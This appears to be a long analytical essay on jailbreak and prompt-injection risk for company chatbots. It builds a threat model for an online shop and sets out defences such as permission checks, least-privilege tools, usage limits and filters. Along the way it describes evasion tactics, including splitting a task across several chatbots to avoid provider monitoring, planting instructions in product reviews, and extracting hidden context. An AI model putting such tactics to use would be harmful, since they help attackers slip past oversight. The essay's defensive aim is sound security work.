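The objection will become stronger if providers begin to check who their users are. Anthropic expects to block high-risk security work on Fable 5 until it has better ways to limit that work to people it trusts. Such checks would achieve less if anonymous visitors could get the same help through a shop's chatbot, although the provider could refuse to unlock those abilities for the shop's account.

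A company chatbot may also have weaker filters. In a March 2024 post included in the series *Prompt injection* (Willison, 2025), Willison notes that many safety features of chat applications are just instructions in a system prompt. A shop that builds its own chatbot on the same model may not include them, but an attacker can usually rent the model without those instructions too. The provider can, however, run its separate filters for every customer. An unfiltered open-weight model on a shop's website gives an attacker little extra capability, since the attacker can download the same model.

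A more serious objection is that customer-facing chatbots are monitored less effectively. Providers look for patterns of misuse across many conversations, and an attacker's questions are harder to spot among a shop's ordinary traffic. Someone could also split a task among several companies' chatbots so that no single customer account showed the whole plan. The criminals in Cisco Talos's logs already divided jobs among sessions this way. Still, no provider monitors a private copy of an open-weight model, and a shop's chatbot is awkward to use for a long project if it refuses most questions unrelated to the shop's products.

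These objections about accounts, filters and monitoring therefore matter mainly when the model can do something dangerous that freely available models can't, and its provider makes it harder to reach directly than through the shop. Few shops need such a model to answer questions about deliveries.

If a shop's chatbot explains how to make a poison, the screenshot has the shop's name on it, and few people will care that another chatbot would have given the same answer. A dangerous answer can therefore also be an embarrassing one. The blame doesn't raise the added chance of harm, so the company should count it as embarrassment. Rufus's list of chemical suppliers, for example, could embarrass Amazon whether or not it helped anyone.

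### Which risk matters more

Willison's 2024 post is an early statement of the view that jailbreaks mainly cause embarrassment. He calls the most common risk "screenshot attacks", in which someone tricks a model into an embarrassing answer and publishes it. He describes a model helping with a real crime as a theoretical worst case. He had not heard of this happening, and he thought motivated criminals had plenty of other sources of information.

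Willison wanted to separate jailbreaking from prompt injection, which he considered far more serious because its effects depend on what an application can access. He repeated the distinction in 2025 in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. He therefore ranks the middle category of harm above embarrassment, at least for applications with private data or powerful tools.

Schulhoff took a similar position in a December 2025 interview. He said that chatbots allow "very limited damage outcomes", while agents can leak users' data or cost a company money. He has little obvious reason to play down attacks. His first competition collected more than 600,000 of them, he writes in *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, and he says in the interview that the filters companies buy for protection don't work. An unofficial summary of the interview, *Sander Schulhoff on AI Security and Guardrails*, even recommends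 spending nothing on AI-specific security for a chatbot that has no tools and affects only the person using it.

But Schulhoff made an exception for chatbots that could help invent a new biological weapon. That is a large exception, because it covers the cases that worry people who fear uplift. Willison's argument about other sources of information is also less convincing for a model that can do what no other source can. When he wrote it, no public model came close to the abilities Anthropic now claims for Mythos 5.

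The opposing view is that easy attacks become a serious danger once models are capable enough. *Anyone Can Jailbreak* (2025) describes jailbreaking as open to lay users and as a high risk in real-world deployments. Ease of use raises the number of attempts and the success rate, but this makes uplift a larger risk than embarrassment only if the answers also add to what users could already do.

Anthropic's 2026 draft is a stronger defence because it includes that condition. If a jailbreak let Fable 5 reliably find kinds of vulnerabilities that no other model could, Anthropic would not want malicious actors to have it. When it announced Fable 5's return, Anthropic promised to monitor the main channels for reporting jailbreaks around the clock and to begin countermeasures as soon as it confirms that a jailbreak is in the most severe class. The company sells the model and wrote the scale it wants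 others to use, so it has an interest in where the lines are drawn. But the principle that severity depends on the added capability is sound.

The argument from alternatives is also incomplete when many chatbots are equally weak. If 10,000 chatbots give access to the same dangerous ability, securing one of them won't stop an attacker, who can use another. Each company can therefore truthfully say that its own chatbot adds nothing to what the attacker can do. Yet securing all 10,000 might stop the attacker, provided that no open-weight model has the ability. This is the best reason to care about every weak chatbot, but the model provider is best placed to act on it, since it can change the model or its filters for all of them at once.

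In June 2026, the US government restricted Fable 5 over a narrow jailbreak. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the report behind the decision at Anthropic's request and said the company was not paying her. According to Willison, she said the model had refused to review insecure code for security problems but had agreed to fix it. The researchers then turned its output into test scripts through several manual steps. She considered this normal defensive work and argued that removing the ability would make the model worse at repairing software.

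Her account is consistent with Anthropic's finding that weaker models could do the same. It doesn't settle whether the government had other reasons for concern, since Anthropic said in its first statement that the order gave no details. But if any successful jailbreak were reason enough to withdraw a capable model, no such model could stay on the market, because Anthropic itself thinks full resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible.

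The order also hurt companies that had done nothing wrong. When Willison's test script lost access to Fable 5 on 12 June, he got an error message with instructions to use Opus 4.8. A company whose chatbot ran on Fable 5 would have had to switch models that evening or leave its customers without an answer.

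## The threat model of a company chatbot when attacks are easy

A company that rents a model chooses what its chatbot can read, what its tools can do and how much each visitor can use it, though it can't control how well the model was trained to resist attacks or when the provider changes or withdraws it. A threat model helps the company make those choices by setting out what it has to protect and who might attack. The online kitchenware shop is a useful example because its chatbot answers questions about products and looks up orders.

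### What the shop has to protect

A shop that runs a chatbot has to protect its reputation, its money, its customers' data, the permissions of the chatbot's tools, and the safety of people who may never visit the site.

A company pays for every answer its chatbot gives. It may also lose money by giving refunds to fraudsters or owing compensation to a customer who relied on a false answer, as Air Canada did. Tool permissions are a separate risk because an attacker who controls a tool may not need any information from the chatbot. The people who took over Instagram accounts through Meta's support assistant only needed it to add an email address.

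A shop can keep attackers from getting customers' addresses through its chatbot by giving the chatbot no access to orders. The shop's reputation is harder to protect, because any chatbot that writes its own replies can write one that embarrasses the shop.

### Who attacks, and with what access

| Attacker | What they want | Access they have | What they mainly threaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bored or angry customers | A funny or insulting screenshot | The chat window | Reputation |
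| People after free computing | Code or other text at the shop's expense | The chat window, sometimes through a program that sends requests automatically | Money, and service for other customers |
| Fraudsters | Refunds, discounts or other people's accounts | The chat window, a customer account, emails to support, product reviews | Money, customer data and tools |
| Researchers | A flaw to report or publish | The same, plus the skill to alter messages that the browser sends | Reputation, if they publish |
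| Serious criminals | Help with a crime elsewhere, or a way into the shop's systems | The same as fraudsters and researchers, plus other AI models | Other people's safety, customer data and tools |

The shop usually can't tell these people apart. Nik Kale told CIO that a company chatbot "authenticates the session, not the intent". A login shows which account someone is using, but not whether a request for code comes from a bored customer or someone looking for a weakness. Justin St-Maurice suggested to CIO that an attacker who gets free code may then ask what else the chatbot will do.

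Some attackers, such as those who plant instructions in reviews, never open the chat window.

Honest customers can also cause damage by accident, because a model may misunderstand them or invent an answer. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines excessive agency as a weakness that lets a model's unexpected output cause damage, whatever made the model go wrong. A refund limit in the shop's payment software protects the shop from both fraud and ordinary mistakes.

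### What changes when people can copy attacks

| | Each attacker must invent an attack | Attackers can copy one |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | Few people have the skill | Anyone who finds the instructions can try |
| Motive | Strong enough to justify hours of work | Boredom or annoyance may be enough |
| First attempts | After somebody has studied the chatbot | On the day it opens, with prompts written for other chatbots |
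| Reach of one discovery | Usually one company | Many companies that share a model or plugin |

Even a low success rate can be a problem when there are many attempts, because one embarrassing answer is enough for a screenshot. Fullpath counted more than 3,000 attempts on the Chevrolet dealer's chatbot in one weekend. If each attempt independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing such an answer, the chance of at least one success would be about 95%.

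However, copied attempts are not independent. If 1,000 people paste the same text into the same chatbot, most will probably get similar results. Their attempts may add little risk if the chatbot resists the text, but nearly all may succeed if it doesn't. A filter that recognises the text can also stop most of them, and the shop can find published prompts where its attackers do.

Small shops used to have some protection because few people would spend hours attacking their sites. That protection is weaker if a shop uses a common plugin, since an attacker can automate one attack against every site that has it. The shop also can't count on a quiet period after launch to learn from minor failures.

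Copying a jailbreak doesn't change what a successful attack can reach. If a shop's order-lookup tool returns only the logged-in customer's orders, a jailbreak that makes the chatbot request someone else's orders will fail whether one person or 10,000 people know it. The shop should therefore expect some attacks to get past the model, and should put its strongest protection around data and tools.

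### Design rules for the chatbot

The following rules apply this reasoning to the shop. None of them covers every risk.

| Rule | Risk it reduces | Risk it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the system prompt as readable | Leaks of passwords and internal information | Visitors can use the instructions to plan an attack |
| Check permissions outside the model | Stolen accounts, improper refunds and leaked records | Rude or false answers, and mistakes in the check itself |
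| Give tools the least access that works | The damage from a successful attack | Misuse of the access that remains |
| Limit length and rate of use | Large bills and loss of service | Slow misuse, or misuse spread over many visitors |
| Filter output as well as input | Offensive, dangerous or confidential answers | Harmful answers that the filter doesn't recognise |
| Keep logs | Attacks that continue unnoticed | Damage done before anyone reads the logs |
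| Test with published prompts | Failures that a visitor could cause by copying | New or reworded attacks |

The system prompt should contain nothing that the shop would mind a visitor reading. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* advises companies to keep passwords and other credentials out of it, and not to treat it as a secret or a security control. The shop should also leave out unannounced discount codes and the private phone numbers of staff. OWASP widened this entry in 2026 and renamed it "Hidden Context Exposure". Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) says the entry now covers everything the software gives the model but not the visitor, including tool descriptions and passages from internal policies. Quarkslab's testers obtained such material from a support assistant that never revealed its system prompt.

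The software that carries out a request should check permissions itself. When the chatbot looks up an order, the lookup software should get the logged-in user's identity from the website and return only that person's orders, whatever order number the model supplies. A visitor who falsely claims to be the manager then gains no extra access, even if the model accepts the claim. OWASP recommends this arrangement for every request that a model sends to another system.

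David C bases the same advice on an old security problem, the *confused deputy*. A confused deputy is a program with special permissions that someone with fewer permissions can trick into acting for them. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers a language model "inherently confusable". He therefore advises developers to ask what an attacker could do with direct access to the chatbot's tools, and to assume that a prompt injection could do the same.

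He also passes on a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and another developer, Baibhav Bista. When a model processes someone's text, its permissions should drop to that person's. If the shop's chatbot reads a stranger's review, it should then be able to do only what that stranger could do. Applied strictly, this rule would switch off order lookup for the rest of the conversation, which could annoy a customer who wants to ask about both a pan and a late parcel. The shop might prefer to keep reviews out of the text the chatbot reads. Kaya and colleagues built a prototype for this purpose that separates user-written content from the rest of a web page.

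Even with good permission checks, a tool should do no more than its job requires. OWASP traces excessive agency to unnecessary functions and permissions, and to too much freedom to act without approval. A chatbot that recommends products may need to read the product list, but it doesn't need to change the list or read the rest of the database. If a chatbot can propose refunds, the payment software can require an employee to approve any above a set amount.

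Ordinary software enforces such limits better than additional instructions to the model do. In Kaya and colleagues' experiments, stricter instructions for the staff-messaging tool made misuse less frequent but didn't stop it. If the messaging software had rejected every link to an outside website, their attack would have failed whatever the model wrote. Approval by an employee is less dependable because an attacker may be able to hide part of a request from the employee, as Ayoub and De Ceukelaire found.

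Usage limits need to cover both the size and the number of requests. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* recommends rejecting unreasonably large inputs, setting quotas for each user, and stopping tasks that run too long. Invicti reports that the 2026 edition also recommends token-based limits and spending caps, because counting requests is no longer enough when one request can make a model reason at length and call several tools.

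A spending cap for the whole chatbot limits the shop's bill, but heavy users could exhaust it for everyone, so the shop also needs a quota for each visitor. Visitors without accounts may be able to get a new quota by switching browsers, so the shop could give logged-in customers a larger quota. Kale also recommends looking for unusual behaviour, such as long answers in a session that doesn't resemble a support query.

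An output filter can check what the model actually wrote, however the visitor worded the request, whereas an input filter has to predict the reply from the visitor's message. According to Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails*, filters usually rely on another generative model and so far fall short. The shop can add some checks that don't depend on a model, such as ordinary software that compares each price in a reply with the catalogue and removes links to other websites. These checks are hard to evade by rewording a request, but they cover only the problems that somebody anticipated.

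Logs need to include everything the model received, including the forged messages and copied reviews that several plugins in Kaya and colleagues' study left out. David C suggests keeping the full input and output and the chatbot's tool calls. Attackers usually have to refine an attack, so repeated failed tool calls may be an early sign of one. Complete logs would also help the shop show that a screenshot is fake. But they contain customers' private messages, so the shop has to protect them and delete them when it no longer needs them.

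Before launch, the shop should try published prompts on its own chatbot, because its first attackers may use the same ones. The tests should cover the shop's rules as well as the provider's, and include attempts to get a false refund, another customer's order and free code. The shop should repeat each prompt, since a model may refuse it once and comply the next time. It should also check what the chatbot's tools did, because the chatbot may refuse in words and still release information.

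A company should repeat the same tests whenever the model changes. An update to GPT-3.5 stopped most published prompts from working, but an update can also weaken a chatbot. DPD blamed one for its chatbot's swearing.

Small companies may find this hard to keep up. Kaya and colleagues found chatbots on small websites that had stopped answering, including two that stopped because their model was out of date and two because nobody had selected a default model. Owners who miss such failures are unlikely to notice when a chatbot becomes easier to fool.

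### How far official guidance supports these rules

The main sources of guidance agree that a company should plan for the model to fail. In announcing its 2026 list, OWASP (2026) quotes the list's founder, Steve Wilson, who recommends "enforceable controls around what these systems can access, decide and do". Invicti quotes the list's advice to developers: "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled." David C reaches the same conclusion in a post for the National Cyber Security Centre, and ties his advice to a standard on basic security requirements for AI systems from ETSI, the European standards body. He adds that a language model may not suit a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

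OWASP's advice on system prompts is less consistent. Its first recommendation against prompt injection, as reproduced by the login software company Auth0, is to set out the model's role and limits in the system prompt. Yet OWASP also advises against using that prompt as a security control. Both recommendations make sense if they apply to different risks. In tests by Kaya and colleagues, strict system prompts curbed off-task use but did little to protect tools. The shop can therefore use the prompt to discourage requests for homework help, as long as it doesn't rely on the prompt to protect anything valuable.

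David C and Piet and colleagues disagree more substantially about filters for known attacks. David C warns against relying on them, yet the filter that Piet and colleagues retrained every week caught nearly all the shared jailbreaks in their tests. They probably disagree because David C is thinking of an attacker who adapts to the filter, while Piet and colleagues are thinking of one who doesn't know it is there. A filter could be worthwhile for a shop whose attackers mostly copy shared jailbreaks, as long as the shop doesn't expect it to stop a fraudster who is willing to experiment.

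The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a general AI Risk Management Framework and a document on generative AI, AI 600-1. Invicti reports that an appendix to OWASP's 2026 list maps all ten of its risks to nine outside frameworks, including these two. The mapping can help a company that already uses NIST's framework find the relevant parts. The mapping shows that the subjects overlap, but not that NIST endorses each of OWASP's measures or that the measures work.

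The evidence behind OWASP's ranking is also limited. For the 2026 edition, OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and could classify 6,639 of them. According to Invicti, three quarters of the ranking's weight comes from a vote among practitioners and one quarter from these incidents. The practitioners put prompt injection first, but Infosecurity Magazine reports that it would not have made the top ten on incidents alone.

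OWASP says few successful prompt injection attacks reach the vulnerability databases because security teams fight them so hard. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if few attacks did serious damage or if companies didn't disclose them. The databases mainly record software flaws, so they may never include an incident in which a shop's chatbot insulted a customer. They also don't count attacks that defences prevented, so they can't be used to measure how much any of the design rules helps.

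By contrast, practitioners voted misinformation near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the incident data, and it finished seventh. This gives the shop a reason to spend some of its security budget on checking that ordinary answers are correct.

The votes matched the incidents much more closely on excessive agency, which rose from sixth place to third. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* links the new list to the growing use of agents. Michael Bargury of Zenity, the firm that attacked a copy of a customer-service agent, says in OWASP's announcement that companies should start by limiting what a fooled agent can reach. Zenity sells security for agents, so he stands to gain from that advice, but Meta's experience with Instagram supports it.

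### What the defences cost

Some of these rules have few drawbacks. Removing a password from the system prompt doesn't inconvenience anyone, and a tool with fewer functions may be simpler to build. But filters and usage limits can affect every customer.

CIO describes restricting a chatbot to business questions as the most straightforward defence, but notes that it is hard to do this without blocking legitimate questions. The number of customers affected depends heavily on how common attacks are. As an invented example, suppose the shop has 100,000 conversations a month and a filter that stops 90% of attacks but also 1% of ordinary conversations. The consultant Brian Levine told CIO that companies should build for a world in which 5% of traffic tries to jailbreak the chatbot. He gave no measurement to support that figure, so the table compares it with a rate of 0.5%.

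| | 0.5% of conversations are attacks | 5% are attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 500 | 5,000 |
| Attacks stopped | 450 | 4,500 |
| Ordinary conversations stopped | 995 | 950 |
| Share of stopped conversations that were ordinary | 69% | 17% |

At the lower rate, the filter turns away more than two honest customers for every attack it stops. If it wrongly stopped only one ordinary conversation in 1,000, as Piet and colleagues' filter did in their tests, it would turn away only about 100 honest customers. A filter that blocks questions a shop considers irrelevant may not be that accurate, because relevance is harder to judge than whether a message contains a known jailbreak.

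Limits on length can also turn away good customers. *This problem might not need a solution* describes a hypothetical customer who has booked a restaurant table for 12 and pastes in every guest's dietary needs, including those of a vegan, a person who keeps strictly kosher and several people with rare allergies. The customer wants the chatbot to check these needs against the ingredients of every dish. Answering would use many tokens, and a filter that checks only length might flag the request as misuse, but the answer could win the restaurant a loyal customer.

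A second model that reviews messages may also slow the chatbot down. Gary Longsine, chief executive of Intrinsic Security, suggested to CIO that companies could reduce the delay by running the review while the main model works on its answer. They would then pay for some answers they throw away. Reviewing the output causes a different delay, since the chatbot has to hold back at least part of its reply until the review is complete. Customers who are used to seeing an answer appear word by word may notice the wait.

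Kate Leggett, an analyst at Forrester, recommends a small language model that covers only a narrow subject, such as the ingredients in a company's products. The company could run this model on its own machines and lock it down. She told CIO that this was the most expensive approach, which probably rules it out for a kitchenware shop. A narrower model also still needs permission checks if it can use tools.

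### Tolerating some off-task use

For some companies, tolerating some free coding may be cheaper than preventing it. In the earlier example of a shop with 100,000 conversations a month, 5,000 coding requests added $87.50 to the bill. Screening every conversation with a second model, at a tenth of a cent each, would cost $100. If that model also wrongly stopped 950 ordinary conversations, and one in 100 of those customers gave up on a purchase, the shop would lose nine or ten orders.

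*This problem might not need a solution* argues for accepting the loss of a few tokens, except at companies that can't accept invented answers. Its writer considers invented answers a much more serious objection to company chatbots. Kale disagrees about the tokens. He compares company chatbots to the web interfaces that firms opened to outside programs in the early 2010s without limiting their use, and then had to restrict after people abused them. He points out that each request to a language model costs far more than a request to one of those interfaces did.

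Both views can be right, depending on the number of requests. An occasional request for a recipe does a shop little harm, but a program that sends requests to its chatbot all day could run up a large bill. A line in the system prompt and a quota for each visitor would discourage both at almost no cost. The shop could then ignore the remaining misuse unless it saw in its logs that the misuse was growing.

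A shop can reasonably tolerate misuse of its chatbot only when the misuse does nothing but use up tokens, as when someone asks for a recipe. Attempts to obtain a refund or another customer's address are different because one success can cost more than a year of free recipes. Requests for dangerous instructions are also different, because most of the harm would fall on people outside the shop.

### Scripted answers instead of generated ones

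A company can also decide not to let a model write its answers. In the simplest version, customers choose from a menu and see text that an employee has written. Customers can also type freely if a language model only selects the best match from a list of approved answers. A copied jailbreak might still fool that model, but the attacker would get the wrong approved answer at worst, rather than insults, free code or dangerous instructions.

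Scripted answers can still be wrong, and the one that misled Moffatt may have been prewritten. Scripts don't make tools safe either. If neither checks who is asking, a password-reset form is as dangerous as a chatbot.

The main disadvantage of a script is that it can't answer questions nobody expected. It couldn't plan a meal for the 12 guests, and customers may get frustrated if its menu of options doesn't include their problem. The DPD incident began with a request the chatbot couldn't handle.

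In a Schneier on Security essay, Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan suspect that an AI agent can be only two of fast, smart and secure. For a drive-through restaurant they would choose fast and secure, with a model trained narrowly on food orders that passes everything else to a manager. This is an informed opinion rather than an experimental result, and even a narrow system needs ordinary limits. They mention a story about a Taco Bell ordering system that crashed when a customer asked for 18,000 cups of water. A maximum order quantity would have prevented the crash.

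The kitchenware shop could combine these approaches. It could use fixed text for refunds, delivery charges and legal terms, where a false answer is most likely to cost money, and let the model compare two frying pans. Staff could handle the rest, but that would cost more in wages, and customers who wrote in the evening might have to wait until morning.
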